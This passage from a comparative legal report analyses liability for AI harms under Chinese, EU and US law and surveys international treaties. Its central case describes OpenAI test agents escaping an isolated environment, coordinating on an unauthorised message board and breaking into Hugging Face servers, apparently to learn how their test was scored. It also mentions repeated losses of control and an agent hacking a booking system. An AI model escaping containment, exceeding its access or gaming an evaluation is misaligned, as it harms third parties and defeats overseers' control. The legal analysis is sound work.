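| Default standard | Fault | Strict for defective products; otherwise national law, usually fault | Negligence under state law |
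| Product liability | Strict for AI in physical goods; generative AI normally falls outside | Strict, and includes software sold after 8 December 2026 | Varies by state; courts disagree about whether software is a product |
| Burden of proof | Claimant; courts can presume facts against a company that withholds data | Claimant; disclosure orders and five presumptions help in product claims | Claimant, with wide powers to demand documents and testimony |
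| Open-source relief | Possible for free code modules with disclosed risks, in intellectual property cases | Non-commercial software is exempt from product liability | No general exemption |
| Duties before harm | Filing, security assessment and labelling, mainly for public services | Risk management and testing for high-risk systems and the largest models | Safety frameworks and incident reports under state laws on frontier models |
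| Criminal negligence | Specific offences only; companies cannot commit negligent homicide | National law; Germany punishes individuals only | Usually requires recklessness or gross negligence; companies can be guilty |

European strict liability and Chinese fault liability differ less in practice than they appear to. A European court examining the agent's design and a Chinese court examining its developer's conduct would both ask whether an approval step was feasible. In the United States, negligence can also concern design. Zhao notes that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram. The European and Chinese tests give different results when a developer took every reasonable precaution and its agent was still less safe than people were entitled to expect.

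The systems differ more on evidence, because American claimants have much stronger powers to obtain it. The same family could therefore win in Chicago and lose in Shanghai under the same standard of care if it could obtain the decisive test report only in Chicago.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a research environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without human instruction. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

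OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI scored the test, though Hugging Face believes they wanted the answers. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The agents ran their code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers by OpenAI's count, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

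Liability depends most on what OpenAI could have known before the attack. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI called the incident as much a failure of alignment (the agents pursued aims their developer did not intend) as of security. The company also conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

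There is little outside evidence on those early signals. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Even so, the public account of May and June comes mostly from OpenAI, whose conduct a court would be judging.

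### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that a careful developer would have contained the models securely, watched them constantly, followed its own internal policies and stopped when there was evidence that the safeguards were failing. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI falsely told customers and the public it was doing these things.

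Bonta's allegation that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes the safeguards used in its public models when it experiments is weaker than it first appears. A developer may have a good reason to do this, since it cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. But removing the safeguards inside a model makes the isolation around it more important, so the allegations about containment and monitoring are stronger.

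The suit makes two kinds of claim. The first concerns the allegedly misleading promises about safety, and relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that the testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. California has used public nuisance against industrial products before. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld an order requiring former sellers of lead paint to help pay for its removal from homes, because they had promoted it despite knowing the danger.

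Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted misled customers instead, and there were 100,000 of them, the penalties would total $500 million. In either case, an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably do more for safety than the penalties.

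Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported OpenAI's spokesperson's reply that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The reply helps OpenAI if nobody yet knows how to solve the problem. But it also makes it easier to argue that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger, because a company that knows its competitors have lost control of their agents has been warned that it could lose control of its own.

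Four campaign groups had filed a broader suit four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and cites incidents including a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private claimants under this law must have lost money or property. California's highest court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its own resources to respond to a threat, so the groups will probably have to show that they did so.

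### An intrusion that nobody intended

No Chinese or European court has ruled on the break-in, so we can only analyze how their law would apply. We assume that the developer and the platform were both in the country concerned, to set aside the problem of enforcing a judgment abroad.

China has no offence of negligent computer intrusion. Article 285 of the Criminal Law, which requires intent, punishes breaking into computer systems used for state affairs, national defence or advanced science. For other systems, it punishes illegally taking data or controlling the system if the circumstances are serious. A 2011 judicial interpretation treats illegal control of 20 computers as serious, so 41 servers might well be enough. Companies can also commit the offence.

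The prosecutor would therefore have to show that someone at the developer knew what the agents would do and allowed it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs, and in China the case could depend on which of the two happened. An engineer who saw that the agents were attacking other companies and let the test continue might have acted with intent under Article 14, while one who never read the alerts was at most careless.

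Two other Chinese offences would be hard to use. Causing a major liability accident (Article 134) can be committed negligently, but a court would have to treat testing a model as production or operations. Refusing to perform network-security duties (Article 286-1) might apply to a developer that defied a regulator's order to isolate its model better and then lost control of it again, but not to the first break-in.

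European and American law leave a similar gap. A 2013 EU directive does not require member states to punish unauthorised access to computer systems unless it is intentional, and the German offence does not cover negligence. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also requires intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could still be liable under the Act, and note that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests.

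*OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, also asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm should be an offence. "Release" would be too narrow for this case, because the experimental models escaped before OpenAI had released them. An offence that covered the break-in would have to punish poor containment. It would be fairer if it applied only after a developer had evidence that its containment was failing, because otherwise it could discourage companies from testing for dangerous abilities at all.

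### Whether the developer was at fault

In a Chinese civil court, Hugging Face would have to prove fault under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, and most of the factors in Article 3 of the 2026 Opinions would support its case. Testing an agent's ability to hack requires more care than testing its ability to write letters. The agents acted for days without effective supervision, and the same failure could have reached almost any computer on the internet. Hugging Face could not foresee the attack or control the agents, which the developer had built and was running.

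The parties would argue most about precautions. After the incident, OpenAI set up more isolated test environments, tightened restrictions on internet access and added monitoring. The speed of these changes suggests that they were technically possible before July, but it does not prove that leaving them out was careless, just as Tesla's quick software repair did not prove negligence in Wei Chao's example. The warning signs from May onwards are better evidence of carelessness. Zhou Guangquan's account of negligence concerns criminal law but could guide a civil judge. Under that account, the developer need not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular, and knowing that its agents could get out would probably be enough.

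An American court applying negligence law would ask much the same questions. Hugging Face would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say that civil suits would most likely depend on whether the developer guarded against foreseeable harm, and that more frequent incidents would make such harm easier to foresee. Duty would be easier to establish than in the Florida State University case, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the break-in.

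Causation would also be simpler to prove than in many AI cases, because the server records can show whose agents did what, and nobody would have to explain why the model attacked.

Some American writers would impose liability without proof of fault. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues, much as Weil does, that advanced AI should be treated as an ultrahazardous activity, but Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of applying negligence law to the development and release of foundation models. The choice might change little in this incident, because the evidence of carelessness is already fairly strong, but it would matter more for a break-in that came without warning.

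### Why a European product claim would fail

Hugging Face could not claim under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive. The July attack came too early for the directive to apply, and a claim on the same facts in 2027 would also fail because only individuals, not companies, can claim.

An individual user whose dataset the agents had opened would also have trouble claiming compensation, because opening a file neither destroys nor corrupts it. The exclusion for professional data would probably also cover many datasets on Hugging Face.

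The developer could probably also rely on the defence for products that it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. A model that exists only in a company's research environment is not on the market. It is less clear whether the model is in service, because the directive defines this as a product's first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The user could argue that running hundreds of agents in a company's own tests is such a use. A court would probably disagree, since otherwise software would be in service from the first time its developer ran it. The defence would be weaker if the agents had run on a model that customers could already buy.

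That leaves national fault law, under which the result could depend on the member state. French law lets claimants recover for almost any loss that someone's negligence directly caused. German law mainly protects listed interests such as health and property. A German court might treat altered data or a disabled server as property damage, but would be more reluctant to compensate Hugging Face for the cost of investigating the incident.

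American law has a similar limit. In 2019 California's highest court refused to let local businesses recover lost income after a huge gas leak, because the leak had not damaged their property or injured them. Hugging Face would need to show that the agents had damaged its systems. The federal hacking statute counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss, but a claim under it again raises the problem of intent.

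Causing a purely economic loss is not in itself unlawful in China either, as the Hangzhou court held. Hugging Face could describe its loss as harm to data it lawfully held. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law has protected such data since October 2025 and forbids businesses from bypassing technical protections to obtain it, though the wording seems aimed at deliberate taking.

So even if a court found the developer careless, Hugging Face might recover little. Bonta's suit avoids this problem because a state can ask a court to remove a public danger without proving what any one victim lost. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a request to remove a danger under Article 1167 of the Civil Code. Hugging Face could use it to demand better isolation, at least while the danger to its own systems continued. Chinese prosecutors can also sue in the public interest, but only in fields that legislation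 specifies, such as pollution and personal information, so a suit over escaping agents would have to fall within a specified field.

### Duties during internal tests

Many duties meant to prevent harm apply only once a product reaches the public. China's 2023 measures on generative AI do not cover purely internal tests, and the EU's AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model is on the market. A company could therefore run a dangerous internal experiment in China or the EU without breaching most of the rules written specifically for AI.

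Exceptions include China's ethics reviews of some projects and the duty to assess internal models in the Illinois Senate's version of the state's frontier law. The Illinois law comes closest to covering the Hugging Face incident because it deals with models that escape their developer's control, but the break-in injured nobody and would have fallen far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

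### The same words for different duties

Much of the apparent agreement on "reasonable care" is only in the wording. In China, a company's best evidence of care is often its security assessment, which mainly tests content, whereas the American frontier laws focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Suppose a model passes the Chinese assessment with acceptable answers to 980 of 1,000 questions, then leaves its test environment and attacks another company. The 980 answers are good evidence that the developer controlled content carefully, but almost no evidence that it took care to contain the model. A developer with provably excellent containment could also fail the Chinese assessment because its model discussed banned political subjects.

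The meaning of "foreseeable" also differs. The dominant Chinese view of criminal negligence requires specific foresight, which would protect a developer that had no reason to think of Hugging Face. American civil courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The European defence for undiscoverable risks depends on the state of scientific knowledge. Signatories could therefore interpret a treaty that made developers responsible for "foreseeable" loss of control in three different ways.

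The term "provider" can also cause confusion. The 2026 Opinions distinguish developers from providers, but in the AI Act the provider is normally the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A rule that put a duty on "providers" could therefore apply to different companies when translated for Chinese and European law.

The agreement is more substantial for agents that exceed their authority. *Acting with AI* (2026) identifies five considerations that matter for agents and are familiar in American tort law: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from an assigned task. Control and foreseeability are also among the Opinions' factors, and China's May 2026 policy on agents deals with authorisation. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives a minor example from Australia, where a man asked his agent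 to get him into a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. A Chinese and an American judge would both want to know what the man had authorised, and whether the developer had seen such behaviour before and could have prevented it. Logs of the agent's actions and the developer's earlier test results would help answer those questions in either court.

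## From national liability rules to international safety norms

Chinese and American judges might want the same logs from an AI company, but neither can easily get them from a company in the other's country or make that company pay damages. If the hospital agent's developer is in Shanghai and the patient dies in Munich, her family can sue in Germany. But if the developer has no assets there, the family may have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment.

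Governments could respond by building safety norms, meaning shared expectations, binding or not, about how developers and states must limit dangers from AI. There are four main ways to get from national liability rules to such norms:

- A liability treaty would require states to agree on who pays, for which harms and in which court.
- International law already gives states a duty to prevent serious cross-border harm, but a state that complained would have to show that the other government had been careless.
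- Common technical standards could tell judges what reasonable care means, if the standards were precise enough to test a system against.
- Sharing incident reports and evidence would require companies to keep records, and governments to let those records leave the country.

### The nuclear liability conventions

Nuclear power is the best precedent for a treaty on companies' liability. In the 1950s governments wanted reactors, but suppliers feared that a single accident could bankrupt them. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 therefore channel liability to the operator, the company that runs the reactor. Victims can claim from the operator without proving fault, but they cannot sue its suppliers, even one that made a faulty valve. States may cap what the operator owes, and the operator must hold insurance or other security. Normally only the courts of the country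 where the accident happened can hear claims, and the other member states must enforce their judgments.

Most EU countries belong to one of these conventions, though Austria and Ireland belong to neither. The United States joined a third, the 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which adds an international fund. China has not joined any of the three.

| | Convention | Who pays | Money available |
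|---|---|---|---|
| China | None | Operator; suppliers are exempt | 300 million yuan from the operator and up to 800 million from the state, under a 2007 government decision |
| United States | Supplementary Compensation | Operators' insurance and pooled contributions, whoever is legally liable | About $16 billion |
| France | Paris | Operator | €700 million from the operator; public funds raise the total to €1.5 billion |
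| Germany | Paris | Operator | No cap; the operator must hold €2.5 billion in security |

China's domestic law thus closely resembles treaties it has not joined. Countries can evidently adopt the same rule without joining the same treaty, but foreign victims then have no guarantee that a court will hear their case or that another country will enforce the judgment. The American system also provides roughly a hundred times as much money as the Chinese one.

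American law reaches a similar result by another method. Victims can still sue a supplier, but the operators' insurance and contributions cover whoever is liable. An exception in the 1997 convention lets the United States keep this system. An AI treaty could similarly let China keep fault liability and the EU keep strict product liability, as long as both ensured that victims were paid.

For the hospital agent, channelling would let the family claim from one company, probably the provider, without having to find out whether the model, the provider's settings or the hospital's staff caused the shutdown. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the agent before covering it. But the nuclear conventions rarely let an operator recover money from its suppliers. An AI treaty should probably allow this more often, because the developer of the underlying model often has the most power to make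 it safer.

Caps are a more serious weakness. If an accident did 30 billion yuan of harm, a Chinese nuclear operator whose liability was capped at 300 million yuan would pay for 1 per cent of it. Insurance can fall short even without a cap. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant had financial security of 120 billion yen at the time of the 2011 accident. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, so the Japanese state had to provide the company with funds.

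### Cosmos 954

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, states rather than companies pay for damage caused by space objects. A state that launches an object, or lets a private company launch one from its territory, is strictly liable for damage on the ground, but liable for damage in space only if it was at fault. China, the United States and most EU countries are parties.

On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a small nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a vast area. Nobody was hurt, but the search and clean-up cost Canada almost 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed about 6 million, mostly for costs it would not otherwise have had. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability.

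The claim shows that strict liability can lead to payment even between Cold War rivals. Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, and the debris left little doubt about whose satellite it was. But Canada waited three years and recovered only about a fifth of what it had spent. The convention defines damage as death, injury or harm to property, and does not mention clean-up costs. Canada argued that radioactive debris had made its land unfit for use, and the settlement left that question open. A state whose companies had spent millions investigating an AI break-in would face the same dispute.

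Individuals cannot bring a claim under the convention, so their government has to do it for them. If a year of diplomacy does not settle the claim, either state can request a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both states have agreed to that.

Making states liable also gives them a reason to regulate. American and Chinese licensing rules both require private launch companies to insure against harm to other people, partly because the government might otherwise have to pay for the damage. A state liable for escaped AI agents would have the same reason to inspect laboratories and demand insurance. But the prospect of liability would also give states a strong reason not to sign the treaty, because they would have to pay for damage caused by companies whose experiments they hardly supervise.

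### What AI lacks

Nuclear reactors are licensed and have fixed locations, and governments register the objects they launch into space. AI models are much harder to trace to an operator once their weights are public. A dangerous agent might be a modified copy of a Chinese model, running on rented American servers for a customer nobody can identify. A rule that channels liability to the operator would then leave the victim with nobody to sue.

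Radiation and falling debris are also easy to recognise as dangers, whereas the harm an AI system does might be a death, a false accusation or a stolen dataset, and the three legal systems differ on which of these to compensate. Commercial pressure for an AI treaty is weaker too. Reactor suppliers refused to export without protection from liability, but AI companies already sell their services worldwide.

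The largest models are more like reactors as long as developers keep them on their own servers. Few companies can train them, the data centres are hard to hide, and the developer can switch a model off. A treaty limited to those companies, and to deaths, injuries and major damage to infrastructure, would therefore be much easier to write than a general one, but it would leave out many of the harms in this debate, including the Nanjing lawyer's invented conviction.

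### A state's duty to prevent cross-border harm

States already have a duty not to let their territory be used to cause serious harm in other countries. In 1941, an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farmland in Washington State. The International Court of Justice has since treated this as a duty of due diligence, meaning that a government must take reasonable precautions but need not guarantee that no harm occurs. In a 2025 opinion on climate change, the court described the standard as stringent.

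Suppose AI agents escaped from a test in California and disabled servers in France. To hold the United States responsible, France would have to show that the American government knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable measures. Showing that the developer was American would not be enough. The government's failure would be hard to prove for a first break-in that even the developer had not noticed, but easier if the government had read reports of 80 earlier escapes and done nothing.

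The duty to prevent cross-border harm is less certain for digital harm than for air pollution. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on this duty, but limited them to harm through "physical consequences". A patient's death might meet that test, but the theft of a dataset probably would not. In 2015 government experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts through computer networks.

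A government that itself uses an AI agent is in a different position, because a state is responsible for what its own organs do. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses when a state would be responsible for such agents and proposes designing them to obey the text of treaties.

The main problem with this duty is enforcement. Neither China nor the United States accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another state normally needs their consent to sue them there. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 contaminated much of Europe, but no government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union. The duty may be more useful before an accident, because it gives other governments a legal reason to ask how a state supervises its laboratories.

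### Standards that courts can use as a measure of care

Technical standards do not require any country to change its liability law. A Chinese judge could use one to decide which precautions were technically possible, an American jury could treat it as evidence of what careful companies do, and a European court could consider it when deciding whether a product was defective. World Trade Organization rules also generally require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

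Cars provide a working example. China, the EU and the United States all belong to a 1998 agreement under which governments write global technical regulations for vehicles. A government that votes for a regulation must begin its own process for adopting it, but may still decide not to adopt the regulation.

The international standards on AI are less useful to a court so far. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI risks. A company could follow it and still sell an agent that can switch off a hospital's records server. A standard for agents would help a judge more if it set requirements that somebody could check, for example:

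- A person must approve any action that could disable a critical system.
- The agent cannot alter or delete its own logs.
- Before release, testers must try to make the agent exceed its permissions, and the developer must record every success.
- During dangerous tests, an alarm must reach someone who can stop all the agents within a set number of minutes.

Courts should still treat such a standard as a minimum, as Chu and Pi would. Otherwise companies, which usually supply many of the experts on standards committees, could largely write the standard they later use as a defence.

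### Shared incident reports and evidence

Aviation has the most developed system for learning from accidents across borders. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes investigates, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, may take part. Investigators aim to prevent another accident and do not assign blame, so they normally keep cockpit recordings and witness statements out of court.

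Rivalry does not necessarily prevent joint investigation. When a China Eastern Boeing crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators helped with the inquiry, and a laboratory in Washington worked on the flight recorders. But three years later the Chinese authorities had not published a final report. A duty to investigate together is of limited use if one government can withhold the findings.

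Nuclear law includes a duty to warn that is separate from liability. Five months after Chernobyl, states adopted a convention that requires them to notify countries that an accident might affect. China and the United States have joined it, although China has never joined the conventions on nuclear liability. Governments may accept a duty to share warnings more readily than a duty to pay compensation.

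Much of the incident reporting on AI already happens at national level. The American state laws on frontier models require it, and Chinese measures in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. But each company reports to the authorities in its own country. An international agreement could define a common form that records the model involved, what it was authorised to do, what it did and which safeguard failed. If the hospital agent's developer had reported a shutdown in Shanghai, a regulator in Munich could have warned German hospitals.

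Reporting and liability conflict to some extent, because a company will be less candid if every report can be used against it. Governments could borrow a compromise from aviation and protect what employees tell safety investigators, but not the underlying facts, such as logs and test results. Victims would still need the logs to prove their case.

Evidence for a lawsuit is harder to obtain than a warning. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The Shanghai developer might therefore be unable to obey a German disclosure order. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the court could then presume that the agent was defective, so the developer might lose because of a restriction it could not lift. Such a ruling would help the family but would not explain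 why the agent shut down the server.

### Enforcing a judgment abroad

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention was meant to make civil judgments enforceable across borders. It has applied in the EU, except Denmark, since September 2023. By 2025 the United States had signed it, in 2022, but not ratified it, and China had taken part in the negotiations but not signed. The convention applies only between states that are both bound by it, so it did not cover judgments passing between China, the United States and the EU.

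Even full membership would leave large gaps for AI. The convention excludes defamation, privacy, intellectual property and the activities of armed forces. For claims about death, injury or damage to tangible property, one ground for enforcement requires the harmful act to have happened in the country whose court gave the judgment. If the developer made its mistake in Shanghai and the patient died in Munich, the family would need another ground to enforce a German judgment, such as the developer having argued the case there without objecting to the court's jurisdiction. This ground also doesn't cover lost data, which is not tangible property, and a court may refuse to enforce punitive damages.

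For now, Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments under bilateral treaties or on the basis of reciprocity. China has treaties covering civil judgments with several EU countries, including France and Italy, but not with Germany or the United States.

The most encouraging precedent is a product liability case. A helicopter made by the Californian company Robinson crashed into the Yangtze in 1994. The company persuaded a Californian court that China was the better place for the lawsuit, then lost in the Chinese court. In 2009 an American federal court enforced the Chinese judgment, worth about $6.5 million. A Wuhan court relied on this case in 2017 when it enforced a Californian judgment, apparently the first time a Chinese court had enforced an American commercial judgment on the basis of reciprocity.

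Judges can still distrust a foreign legal system as a whole. In 2021 a New York judge refused to enforce a Chinese judgment on the ground that China's courts lacked independence. An appeal court reversed the decision the next year, but such uncertainty would make it hard for the family in Munich to plan. Reciprocity is also uncertain in Germany, where a Berlin court accepted in 2006 that China offered it but a Saarbrücken court disagreed in 2021.

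A country can avoid much of this problem by making someone within its borders liable for an imported system. The EU's directive already lets victims sue an importer or authorised representative. Compulsory insurance for that company would ensure it could pay, and the family would never have to ask a Chinese court for help.

### What governments have signed

Governments have been busy with AI agreements, but most of these say little about who must compensate victims.

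| Initiative | Who joined | Liability, remedies or accountability |
|---|---|---|
| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Nobody signs it; China proposed it | Traceability and risk assessment, but no liability rules |
| Council of Europe convention, opened September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States | Accountability, and remedies for human rights violations |
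| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 38 founding members, including China, Russia and Brazil | Addresses risks collectively; no known liability clause |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing and incident alerts; no compensation scheme reported |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal, 23 November 2026 | An appeal to all countries | Independent oversight; no compensation scheme reported |

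The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes furthest. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU.) The convention requires states to ensure accountability for harm that AI does to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Article 9), and to provide effective remedies for human rights violations (Article 14). It does not specify whether developers are liable without fault or how much they must pay. States have considerable freedom in how they apply the convention to private companies. GPPi, a Berlin think tank that studied the negotiations, describes trade-offs the parties made to reach consensus.

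According to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, the convention does not apply to systems still in research and development unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The break-in at Hugging Face might therefore fall outside it. In August 2026 the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) wrote that no state had ratified the convention, although the European Commission had proposed in June 2025 that the EU do so.

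The World AI Cooperation Organization is China's main institutional project. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and most of its members are from the Global South. The first signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Pakistan, Serbia and South Africa. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of July. China was the first to ratify, on 6 November, when the organisation had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November that Russia's government had also accepted the agreement.

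According to Magliveras, the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Its aims include wider access to AI, shared governance rules and technical standards, and collective action on risks. In describing its articles, he mentions no clause on liability. The governing council decides by consensus where possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. With 38 members, 26 would be enough for a meeting, and 18 of those could pass a decision. The organisation could therefore adopt a common standard fairly easily, but the standard would not bind the American companies that develop many of the most advanced models.

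Outside experts doubt that the World AI Cooperation Organization will mainly make rules. Veronika Blablová, in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks Chinese norms may spread more through the models and infrastructure that members adopt than through documents. She adds that some leading Chinese models have been easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, so stricter testing under the organisation could make AI safer. Michael Caster of the rights group ARTICLE 19 fears that the organisation will promote state control of information and compete with rules based on human rights.

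Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reports that on 23 November he asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Such oversight could produce evidence for courts, but a year is very little time to negotiate a treaty on compensating victims.

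The Paris Call is closer to the incident-sharing approach. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that its signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert system without the two leading AI powers would miss many serious incidents, although OpenAI and Anthropic could still send alerts about their own.

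Participation in earlier texts is also uneven. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) cites a UN finding that only seven states had adopted all the AI governance documents the UN examined, while 118 had adopted none.

### What Chinese scholars propose

Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai argue in *全球人工智能治理趋势* (2026) that countries cannot soon agree on one demanding set of rules. They recommend starting with cross-border risks such as cyberattacks, disinformation and misuse of models, where each country would accept limits if the others did too.

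The group proposes that governments define "intolerable" risks, including highly autonomous systems that escape control, misjudgments by autonomous weapons, and AI attacks on power grids, financial systems or satellites. Governments would back these red lines with better ways to trace incidents and establish who was responsible, which the group expects to deter violations. In less sensitive areas, such as privacy and employment, countries could keep different rules.

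This is close to a liability norm, but tracing an attack to a laboratory does not settle the hardest questions, which are whether the company or its government must pay and which court decides. Deterrence also works only if the accused country accepts the evidence, which would be more likely if an independent technical panel had access to the logs.

Yao and colleagues also propose what they call interface cooperation, meaning agreement on data formats, testing tools and ways for systems to work together, even while governments compete over chips and models. They want the UN to be the main forum, and informal talks between experts to continue when official ones stall. They suggest starting with safety testing and incident reporting, which they see as less politically sensitive.

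In a second Fudan report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) deal more directly with responsibility. They note that developers, data suppliers, platforms and users can each blame the others after an accident, and they call for clear chains of responsibility, preserved logs, audits, and a rule that humans are ultimately responsible in high-risk uses. They also propose a more ambitious idea, an ethical contract between humans and superintelligent machines. This would be much harder to turn into law, because nobody knows how to enforce such a contract against the machine.

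Some Chinese jurists have worked directly on international proposals. Zhang Linghan, who led the 2024 scholars' draft of an AI law, served on the UN's advisory body on AI. The body's final report that year recommended an exchange through which standards bodies would compare and coordinate their work. This fits the standards approach well, though the report did not recommend that courts use the results.

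### Whether liability is a workable starting point

Liability has several advantages as a subject for negotiation. China, the EU and the United States already make companies pay for some harm done through AI, so none of them would have to accept an entirely new principle. They could also negotiate it without agreeing on censorship, human rights or whether AI systems are conscious. Yao and colleagues, who are otherwise pessimistic about rivalry, think the major powers minimally agree on risk categories, model testing, safety reviews and chains of responsibility.

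A narrow agreement also has support outside China. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), which draws on 714 international policy documents, recommends cooperation in specific fields rather than a comprehensive agreement on broad principles. Preventing deaths caused by AI agents in hospitals could be one such field, since every government wants this and few hospital logs contain military secrets.

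Rivalry between countries is still a strong objection. Yao and colleagues warn that companies may train or run models wherever the rules are weakest, and that countries may then lower their standards to attract them. A government that thinks AI will decide its military and economic position may not want its leading company to pay billions to foreigners. The helicopter case shows that rival countries can enforce each other's judgments, but enforcing a $6.5 million judgment against a helicopter maker is a far smaller concession than enforcing one that would ruin a country's leading AI company.

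Secrecy makes the problem worse because a court needs the records that companies and governments most want to protect. Neutral experts could examine a model on its developer's premises and give the court only their findings. They would need enough access to notice if the developer had left something out.

Where governments distrust each other's courts, arbitration may be more acceptable. China, the United States and all EU countries belong to the 1958 New York Convention, which requires them to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. But arbitration needs consent, and a patient who has never heard of the developer has no contract with it. A treaty could solve this by requiring developers of the most advanced models to agree in advance to arbitrate claims from injured strangers. Another option is mediation. The *Convention on the Establishment of the International Organization for Mediation*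 (2025), signed in Hong Kong, created a body to mediate disputes, but a mediator cannot force an unwilling company to pay.

Compensation comes only after a disaster, which is an especially serious problem if the developer could never pay for the damage. This is a weaker objection to liability treaties as a whole, because they can also impose duties beforehand, as the nuclear conventions do by requiring insurance before a reactor starts. For an accident that might kill thousands of people, the duties to test, report and stop a system matter more than the size of the award.

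### Military and national-security uses

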